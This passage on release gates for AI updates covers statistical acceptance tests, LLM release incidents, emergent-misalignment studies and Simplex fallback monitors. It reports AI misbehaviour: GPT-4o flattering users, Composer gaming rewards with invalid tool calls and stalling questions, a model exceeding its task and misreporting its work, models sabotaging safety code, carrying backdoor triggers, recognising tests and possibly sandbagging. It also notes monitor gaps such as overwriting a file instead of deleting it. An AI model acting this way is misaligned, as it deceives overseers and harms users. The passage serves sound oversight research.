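TRUST uses a betting test like PACE's, with the odds adjusted for the margin. If the stake is half of current wealth, a win multiplies wealth by about 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. Ties count in the candidate's favour because they are evidence that it isn't 10 points worse. TRUST averages the results of four stakes, from 10% to 75%, so it depends less on the choice of a single stake than PACE does.

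TRUST also corrects for reusing tasks. In each round it draws up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200 and keeps track of which ones it has used before. The more likely the next task is to be an old one, the better the candidate has to do. With the setting used in the main experiments, a candidate tested only on old tasks has to show that it is less than 8 points worse than the incumbent, compared with less than 10 points on new tasks.

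The guarantee therefore assumes that reusing tasks inflates an unacceptable candidate's score by no more than 2 points on average. The operator has to choose this allowance, and Gao and colleagues give no method for estimating it from data. If the proposer fits its changes closely to old tasks, the inflation could be much larger. On one set of questions, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement fell from 23% without the correction to 10% at the main setting, and to zero with a correction three times as strong. These shares come from only five runs at each setting.

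Gao and colleagues tested the gates with two language models on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, and checked every decision on 300 separate tasks. Under the greedy gate, 45.59% of accepted updates brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. In one greedy run, the agent adopted an instruction to consider, before finishing, whether its program would pass the first supplied example. The instruction corrected a program that had sorted a list in the wrong direction, and the test score rose, but performance on the separate problems fell.

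The final scores were much closer together. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, the greedy gate 23.6 and PACE 22.4. The greedy gate finished ahead of TRUST in two of the six combinations of tasks and model. TRUST's clearest advantage was steadiness, which matters to anyone who uses the system between updates. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points under TRUST and almost 5 under the greedy gate.

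All the gates started from an agent with deliberate weaknesses, so large improvements were available early. Even so, TRUST accepted only 11–21% of the candidates that were real improvements, while PACE accepted 4–16% and the greedy gate accepted 38–60%. An agent with only small improvements left to make might progress little under TRUST or PACE.

The theorem also limits a different quantity from the measured 2.78%. It allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to be at least 10 points worse than the version they replace, and it doesn't count smaller losses. TRUST compares each candidate only with the latest version, so three successive losses of 9 points would add up to 27 points without raising the false evolution rate. This bio-creep did not happen in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. An operator could add a test against older versions, as BAC does.

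### Losses that an average hides

Accepted changes can also damage abilities the agent already had. If an edit lets the agent solve ten new tasks but breaks nine old ones, the average score rises and the greedy gate accepts the edit, even though the agent is now worse for users who relied on those nine. Wang and colleagues measured this damage in agents that keep a skill document, a set of written instructions the agent edits as it learns. Under an existing system with a greedy gate, accepted edits broke 2.4% to 45.6% of solved tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task.

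Their gate, SAGE, counts wins w and losses ℓ task by task and applies three conditions. The weighted gain w − λℓ must be positive, where λ ≥ 1 is the number of wins needed to offset one loss. The edit may break no more than a set share of the tasks the incumbent solves. Finally, there must be too many wins to explain by chance, given the number of decisive tasks.

With λ = 1, the third condition is equivalent to testing whether a coin is fair. At the 5% level, five wins and three losses fail, because a fair coin gives at least five heads in eight tosses 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses pass, because a fair coin gives eight heads in a row only 0.4% of the time. With λ = 2, the test assumes a coin that lands heads two times in three. That coin gives eight heads in a row 3.9% of the time, so eight straight wins only just pass.

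Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the greedy gate on five sets of tasks and four language models. SAGE broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of the 20 combinations and the same share in the other. The greedy gate did the most damage on the office tasks, where it broke between 39% and 46% of solved tasks, depending on the model, while SAGE broke none. SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. The task-by-task comparison alone, with no significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points, which suggests that penalising losses matters more here than guarding against luck. But Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and they had to tune λ and the other settings on separate data.

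SAGE would help with a fault like the one that affects only the small bank's messages, provided the test set includes some of those messages. It also needs tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. Like PACE, it limits the error for one fixed pair of versions and reuses its test set from round to round, so it offers no guarantee for the whole run.

### From prompts to weights

None of the experiments with PACE, TRUST and SAGE changed the model's weights. The gates use only paired scores, so an operator could apply them to a retrained model too. ZayxShawn makes a similar argument for agents that change their own code or skills, but has tested only changes to prompts.

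Retrained models may be harder to approve with these tests, because retraining can fix many answers while breaking many others. Suppose a new prompt wins ten tasks and loses none, while a retrained model wins 30 and loses 20, so that both solve ten more tasks than the incumbent. The prompt passes PACE easily, but the retrained model fails with a final wealth of about 0.18. It also fails SAGE's test, since a fair coin gives at least 30 heads in 50 tosses about 10% of the time. The operator would need many more tasks to approve it. Reusing test tasks is also riskier with retraining if they leak into the training data, because a model can memorise far more answers in its weights than a proposer can fit into a prompt.

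Retraining usually takes longer than editing a prompt, so it produces fewer candidates. The mail provider tests 12 filters a year, each on fresh mail. It can keep the yearly risk of a false acceptance below 5% by limiting the risk in each test to about 0.4%. This requires larger samples but no new statistical method. To guard against bio-creep, the provider should also keep January's filter and run it on December's mail.

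## Release tests for large language models

Gates such as PACE and SAGE count wins and losses on tasks that have a right answer. Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no right answer, and an accurate reply can still encourage someone in a bad decision. Developers of large language models therefore collect several kinds of evidence about a candidate, and people weigh that evidence before deciding whether to release the model.

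### What the gate consists of

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved updates to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one candidate, and evaluated it in four ways.

| Part of the gate | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suites | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Evidence to weigh |
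| Expert testers | How the model came across in long conversations with staff | Evidence to weigh |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, also answers about suicide and health | Could block a release |
| Comparison on live users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two replies, patterns of use | Evidence to weigh |

The last test was an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the candidate while everyone else kept the incumbent. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating something false as fact), but it used these tests more to track progress than to block releases.

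By September 2026 the list was longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), and whether the model obeys restrictions and deals honestly with users. It includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. OpenAI also repeated the jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing periods, and simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming agent. This is a large sample for a language model, but even if the tasks were independent and nothing had gone wrong on any of them, the zero-failure formula would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports many of the same categories for an October update to smaller models.

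Capability thresholds differ from the other tests because a candidate can cross one by being good at something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model, but initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. A version can therefore pass the gate for some users but not others, which the simple rule for V(t) doesn't allow for.

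In all four cases below, the company that built the model also judged whether it was good enough, and that company earns money from releases. Outside evaluators add evidence, but the company decides whether to release the model.

A release test can fail to stop a faulty model because nobody measured the fault, or because somebody noticed it and the people in charge released the model anyway. The first case calls for a new test, and the second for a rule, written before the results come in, about which results stop a release.

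### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it had offered in ChatGPT for almost a year. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them relied on it for very personal advice.

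The fault probably came from a combination of changes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

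Two new training signals that would each be harmless alone can together make training favour flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. A new signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9 but counts for a quarter as much, so the totals are 0.875 and 0.825, and the honest reply still scores higher. Adding a second new signal with the same scores and weight brings the totals to 0.95 and 1.05, so the flattering reply now scores higher.

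OpenAI tested the combined model, and most of the evidence favoured release. Results on the fixed suites were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the candidate. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and no release test measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company decided to release the model based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

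Both kinds of failure occurred here. OpenAI failed to measure the problem because it did not test for sycophancy. A larger A/B test would not have made up for this, since it would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI also failed to act when it overruled its testers. That is easier to forgive, because their complaint was vague, and a gate that rejects a candidate whenever an expert feels uneasy will reject many good ones. But OpenAI could have kept the incumbent in service while it investigated, as the operator does in Lonkar's scheme when the evidence is inconclusive. The testers' unease was a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what they had noticed.

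Staff watched early usage over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday 28 April they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The faulty version therefore served ordinary users for about four days in place of the previous one.

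OpenAI then changed its procedure. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It added sycophancy tests and planned an optional early-access phase for some releases. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it had expected the effects to be subtle. The new tests address the earlier failure to measure sycophancy. The promise to listen to testers is harder for outsiders to check, because it sets no threshold for how much concern would stop a launch.

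### Composer and feedback from users

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, uses customers' reactions to train its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that starts by collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs the updated model through several test suites, including its own CursorBench, and puts it into service if there is no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which leaves little time for testing.

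This method is attractive because the model trains with real users. Developers can simulate a computer well for a model to practise on, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster.

The danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Composer did this at least twice. It calls tools, for instance to read a file, and the training software originally threw away any example with an invalid call. In one case, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then got no penalty. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

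In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, so no single question would have looked suspicious. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking, and the share of replies with edits kept falling. Staff caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

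A release gate that uses the share of edits users keep could easily miss a drop in how often the model edits, and might even reward it. Suppose that 80 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of the edits Composer makes for them, while the other 20 are risky and users keep half. If Composer edits every time, users keep 82 of 100 edits. If it answers all the risky requests with questions, they keep 72 of 80. The rate rises from 82% to 90%, even though users get ten fewer edits that they wanted. Jackson and colleagues give no sign that their 2.28% gain arose this way, but an operator who uses such a rate in a gate should also count how often the model edits.

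Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in service than in a simulation, because real users object when they don't get what they need. This is convincing for programming, where a bad edit tends to cause trouble soon, but less convincing for a chatbot. GPT-4o's users rated the flattering version highly, so the people who were supposed to catch the fault helped produce it. Even in programming, the argument depends on quick feedback. Most of Composer's users respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, and users will then respond less often.

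### Faults in the machinery around the model

A candidate can also pass every test and then behave differently in service because of the equipment that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults of this kind, which worsened its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and through several cloud services, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

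The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic caused many more requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server usually stayed there.

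The second fault was a wrong setting on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to a question in English might have Thai characters in the middle.

The third fault was in a shortcut Anthropic used to find the most likely next words quickly. With certain settings, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. A patch that engineers wrote in December 2024 for a different problem accidentally hid the fault until August 2025, when they fixed what they thought was the underlying problem and removed the patch. The fault came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so a test system that differs slightly from the live service might never show it.

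Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the models by hand, and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations still missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The fault may also have affected too few requests at first to show in an average score. Suppose a test sends 1,000 tasks through the live service, and normal requests succeed 80% of the time but misrouted ones only 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Yet a user whose whole conversation is stuck on the wrong server has a much worse tool. With 16% misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points, which the test would probably detect.

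Users started to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. The company says the first complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation. Privacy rules limited what engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. This was mainly a failure of measurement, but Anthropic also failed to act, because complaints rose sharply on 29 August and nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

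Anthropic's main remedies were to build evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and to run them continuously on the live service. Continuous tests can also show that the version already in service has got worse, which testing only new versions would not reveal.

More sensitive tests do not help if they cover too little. In April 2026 Anthropic added the instruction about wordiness to Claude Code's prompt, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. InfoQ reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Complaints led the company to run a broader set of tests, which showed a 3% drop in quality on two models. Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty changes. With enough of the surrounding code, the newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug that cleared Claude's memory, and Opus 4.6 did not. Automatic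 review might therefore catch some faults before any test of the model's answers, although review is easier when somebody already knows that the code contains a bug.

### A candidate that OpenAI turned down

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to do more complicated work in ChatGPT and Codex with less supervision. In internal tests it sometimes continued past its assigned task without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1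 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

The candidate was better in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. An agent that looks for a way round every obstacle will finish more tasks, but it will also try to get round obstacles that are there on purpose. A gate based only on the share of tasks completed would have favoured GPT-6.1.

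In this case, OpenAI had the measurement and acted on it, which also fits the procedure it adopted after the GPT-4o episode. In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but in 2026 a poor result on honest reporting helped stop a major release. This is only one case, and almost all the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

During the hold, GPT-6 Astra stayed in service as the incumbent. OpenAI had found it better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that AISI found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both findings may be correct, because the tests were different. A gate that requires a candidate to be "no worse than the incumbent" at staying within its authorised scope could therefore pass or fail the same candidate depending on the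 test.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. Free Press Journal reports that the company had announced a pause in training its most capable models on tasks involving external tools a few days before it scrapped GPT-6.1. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which concerns how models report obstacles. According to the main findings, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests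 it refuses.

So the candidate that passed was still somewhat worse than the incumbent at one kind of honest reporting, and dishonest reporting was one of the reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have reduced the problem to a level it considers acceptable. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Jain described the standard in words and the press reports gave no scores. Bio-creep will result if each later version does a little worse on the same measure.

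### Why the gate must test more than the changed skill

When engineers retrain a model to write better code, it is unsafe to save time by testing only its code, as a series of experiments shows. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The training task was narrow, and the examples did not discuss ethics or the place of AI in society.

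The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave dangerous advice. In some, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions.

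The effect did not appear in two control experiments, one that used secure code and one that used the same insecure code but had the user in each example ask for it for a computer security class. Because the flawed code was identical, the damage seems to come from examples in which the assistant quietly harms somebody who trusts it. Plausibly, the easiest way for the network to fit such examples is to shift towards a generally malicious character, since it has already learned from its original training text how such characters talk.

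Other groups soon produced the same effect with other kinds of training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports it after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The rate of misaligned answers reached 40%, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect, and that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

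The effect varies widely between models. In the first experiments, Betley and colleagues found it weaker in the open models they tried than in GPT-4o, and almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These studies also used unusually bad training data, often with a harmful answer in every example. An ordinary update mixes a few bad examples with many good ones, so rates of 20% or 40% are a poor guide to what an operator should expect.

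Reward hacking is a more realistic route. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming exercises that allowed cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other behaviour and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider effects largely disappeared. This again suggests that the wider effects depend on how the training presents the behaviour. Composer's broken tool calls were a mild form of cheating, and Jackson and colleagues report no test for wider effects.

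A broad check can require far fewer tests than the thousands of tasks needed to rule out a rare failure. If a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions, 14 answers are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and at a rate of 6% it takes 49. The hard part is choosing the questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made their model behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent, so a release test limited to conversation would have passed it.

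Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase, it almost never gave a misaligned answer, so an operator who did not know the phrase would probably have approved it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make good results weaker evidence of how they will behave in service. According to passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than its predecessor. Thezvi argues that equal scores on alignment tests should therefore count as a decline, and suspects that the model held back on some biology tests, where OpenAI found little progress and an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. This suspicion is hard to confirm because the two sets of tests may have measured different things. Running more tasks of the same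 kind would not settle the question, since a larger sample reduces chance variation but not the error that comes from a model recognising the test. An operator can make the test look more like ordinary work, as OpenAI tried to do with its Codex tasks, or let the candidate handle a small share of real work under supervision.

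## Running a candidate with a fallback ready

Real work exposes faults that release tests miss, but those faults then affect real users. An operator can limit the damage with a fallback. If the fallback can always take over in time, the candidate can start work before anyone has shown it is safe.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed this idea for factories and other plants where changing the control software is risky. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had found a way to raise the yield. It required only a minor software change, but the technician who wrote the original software had left the company, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production. The line manager persuaded the company to leave the software alone.

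Critical plants often run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This protects against a broken computer but makes upgrades harder. If the operator upgrades one of three computers, the other two outvote it, however good the new version is. If the operator upgrades two, the new version controls the plant even if it has a bug. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

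Their Simplex architecture avoids the paradox by giving the programs different jobs. An unverified controller, such as a candidate, runs the plant. A monitor checks the plant's state, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the plant gets too close to danger. The two controllers may give quite different commands, because the monitor checks only whether the plant stays within its limits.

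In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pole while members of the audience put bugs into the control program. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but could not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process, so that engineers could upgrade the controller while the process was running. According to Crenshaw (2008), the version Sha published in 2001 applies much more widely, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

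### When the fallback must take over

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Suppose a driverless van is travelling at speed v towards a stopped lorry at distance d. The fallback brakes with deceleration a, and it takes τ seconds to detect the danger and apply the brakes. The van stops in time if

d > vτ + v²/(2a).

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, the van travels 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 18.75 metres while braking. The fallback must take over while the lorry is still more than 26 metres away. At twice the speed, it needs 90 metres. A cautious designer would also assume that the unverified controller does the worst thing it can during the reaction time. If the van accelerates at 3 m/s² for that half second, the distance needed at the lower speed rises to about 31 metres.

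The van's recoverable region is the set of speeds and distances from which the fallback can still stop the van. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region R more generally, as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. Before each action, the monitor calculates which state the action would lead to. If that state might be outside R, the fallback acts instead.

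To prove safety, suppose the system is in R. The monitor accepts a proposed action only if the next state will be in R. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts, and by the definition of R the next state is still in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so a system that starts in R never reaches an unsafe state. The proof does not depend on how the unverified controller works, so the guarantee holds even if the controller is a neural network far too large for any verifier.

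The guarantee depends on the monitor's measurements and its model of the system. If the road is wet and the van can brake at only 3 m/s², a monitor that assumes 6 m/s² might accept a distance of 30 metres as safe. The van would then hit the lorry at about 34 km/h, although every component worked as designed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha likewise note in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system responds so much that a Simplex design for the intact system no longer works. The safety case must also account for time. Tabatabaeipour and Blanke, in *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, count the time needed to detect a fault, locate it and recover from it, which corresponds to τ plus the braking time in the van example.

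Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks made while the system runs can replace the advance proof that the fallback is safe, so the fallback itself can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

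### Retraining while the fallback acts

In the early Simplex designs, an unverified controller that made a dangerous move stayed off until a person turned it back on. Phan and colleagues wanted a learned controller to resume control automatically and be less likely to repeat its mistake.

Their main example is a small simulated rover that has to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s and it brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.2 metres to stop. It must also stay 0.2 metres clear of any obstacle, and the sensors' blind spots add another centimetre. At full speed, its state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The monitor simulates each proposed action for a tenth of a second and calls the fallback if the result would be unrecoverable. The fallback stops the rover, turns it in a safe direction and drives it away. The network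 gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, because with a lower threshold control might keep switching between the network and the fallback.

While the fallback drives, the network runs in shadow mode: it keeps proposing actions, but nobody carries them out. A simulator calculates what each proposal would have done. Training heavily penalizes proposals that would have been unrecoverable and adjusts the network's weights at every step.

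Across 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, and the network received 70,974 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested four versions of the network without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points.

| Updates during service | Runs that needed the fallback | Runs that reached the target | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
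| 70,974 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Three million further steps of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the network had gone wrong. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the figures are little evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar terrain.

The retrained network goes back into service without having to pass a test first. The monitor makes this safe, but the new version may still be worse at its job. After 20,000 updates, the rover timed out more often than at the start and its average reward was lower. A hold-and-verify policy could keep the earlier weights in service until the new ones pass a performance test, and use Simplex only for safety.

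The way the fallback's corrections enter the training data also affects how safely the candidate acts. In a separate experiment with a balancing pole, Phan and colleagues trained some networks on the fallback's action whenever their own was unsafe. The training data therefore left out the consequences of the networks' mistakes, and all of these networks proposed an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 test runs. Networks that were instead penalized for their own unsafe proposals never proposed an unrecoverable action in testing. An operator who trains a model on logs in which a safety filter has already replaced the bad actions could have the same problem.

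Online retraining can be fast enough for small networks. In experiments on an ordinary laptop, reported in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the network could safely have taken control again.

An artificial pancreas shows how weak a fallback can be. It measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin, but it cannot remove excess insulin, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. The monitor must therefore use a simulation of the patient's body to reject unsafe doses before the pump delivers them. Phan and colleagues started with a deliberately undertrained network that needed the fallback in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, the network needed it in none. If the simulation misjudges how a particular patient responds to insulin, though,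 switching off the pump may come too late.

### Which conditions an agent can meet

Simplex requires a danger that the monitor can measure, a fallback that can always recover, and enough time to switch. A software agent can meet all three requirements for some actions, such as when the office agent deletes files while tidying. A monitor can check which file each command would delete before the command runs. Unlike a van in motion, the command can wait until the check is finished. The operator can also enlarge the recoverable region by moving every deleted file to a bin for 30 days. The fallback can then restore any file within that time, and the monitor mainly has to stop the agent from emptying the bin.

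Emails are harder to handle because nobody can recall them reliably. The monitor must check each email before it is sent, and the danger depends on what the text means. A rule can block addresses outside the company, but no simple rule can detect whether a message to a colleague reveals confidential information.

The monitor also has to cover every way the agent can act. In Sha and colleagues' design, the safety unit handles all communication between the unverified programs and the other parts of the system, because otherwise it could not keep those parts in a safe state. An agent that can write and run its own programs can act in many ways. For example, if the monitor checks only the delete command, the agent can still destroy a file by overwriting it with an empty one.

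Stopping is the usual fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to two systems with deep-learning components, describes the safe controller as typically a simple halt or a safe operation from classical control. But an agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave the company with two incomplete copies. To make stopping safe at any point, the designer would have to keep the old copy intact until the new one is complete.

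A chatbot that gives personal advice meets few of the conditions. Nobody can write down harm as a limit on a measurement, so the monitor is usually another learned model, and it makes mistakes. The fallback might be a refusal, which can hurt somebody who needs urgent help, or the incumbent, which has passed tests but has not been proved safe. The operator has time to check each reply before the user sees it, but the flattery in the GPT-4o update did its damage over many replies, few of which would have looked dangerous alone. The monitor and fallback therefore act only as a filter that reduces the failure rate. If the candidate writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the filter catches 90% of them, users will see a harmful reply once in 100,000 times. The operator has to measure both rates by testing, and the filter may miss the same kinds of harm that the candidate's training missed.

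The software that runs a language model is a more promising place for a fallback. The same weights can give different answers on different serving software, because the programs may add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) proposes a contract that limits how far a new, faster serving program may differ from a slower reference program. If the new program meets every limit, the operator promotes it. The system logs minor breaches. For moderate ones, it freezes the promotion or sends the affected requests to a more precise program, and for severe ones, it returns to the reference program.

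The contract applies each limit separately to chosen groups of requests, such as medical questions or prompts where the model's top two choices for the next word are nearly tied. Differences are unevenly spread, and an average over all prompts could hide them. In tests with 500 prompts on a model with seven billion weights, two low-precision methods for the same calculation gave a different most likely next word on 8% of prompts, mostly ones where the top two words were nearly tied.

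Here the danger is measurable and the fallback is already running, but the contract measures only distance from the reference program. If the model gives dangerous advice when run on the reference program, an exact copy of that advice meets the contract. Wu and Xu also ran their tests offline, so they have not shown how well the switching works with live requests.

### Shadow running

Even without a recoverable region, an operator can limit the harm by exposing users to the candidate gradually. The most cautious way is shadow running, in which the candidate receives real requests and the operator records its outputs but does not use them.

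The original upgrade procedure for Simplex already included shadow running. In Sha and colleagues' version, the new program starts up beside the old one and receives the same inputs. The system monitors the new program's output until it settles, then turns the old program's output off and the new one's on. If several programs have to change together and one switch fails, the system goes back to all the old programs.

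This works very well for the spam filter. The candidate can classify every incoming message while the incumbent's decision determines where the message goes, so the candidate's mistakes don't affect users. The provider can then compare both filters' decisions with what users later report. The main costs are the extra computing and the labels.

Shadow mode works less well when one action affects the next. Suppose the incumbent agent opens a customer's contract and the candidate would have opened the invoice. The operator can record that choice, but can't see what the candidate would actually have done next, because the contract was opened instead. Phan and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a single step of the rover's motion. To follow an office agent for longer, the operator would need a copy of the files, the mail server and everything else the agent might use. Chatbots have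 a similar limit in shadow mode, since nobody can observe how a user would have answered a reply they never saw.

Disagreements between the two versions are also hard to interpret. In Wu and Xu's tests, running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most likely next word on 1% of prompts, even with the same weights. Retraining adds more variation. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, retrained four small language models on the same data with a different random seed and gave the old and new versions 2,340 programming questions. Average accuracy was about the same, but each pair had between 90 and 144 questions that only one version answered correctly. An operator who investigates every disagreement in shadow mode will spend much of the time on noise. It helps to first measure how often the incumbent disagrees with a second copy of itself.

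### A small share of live traffic

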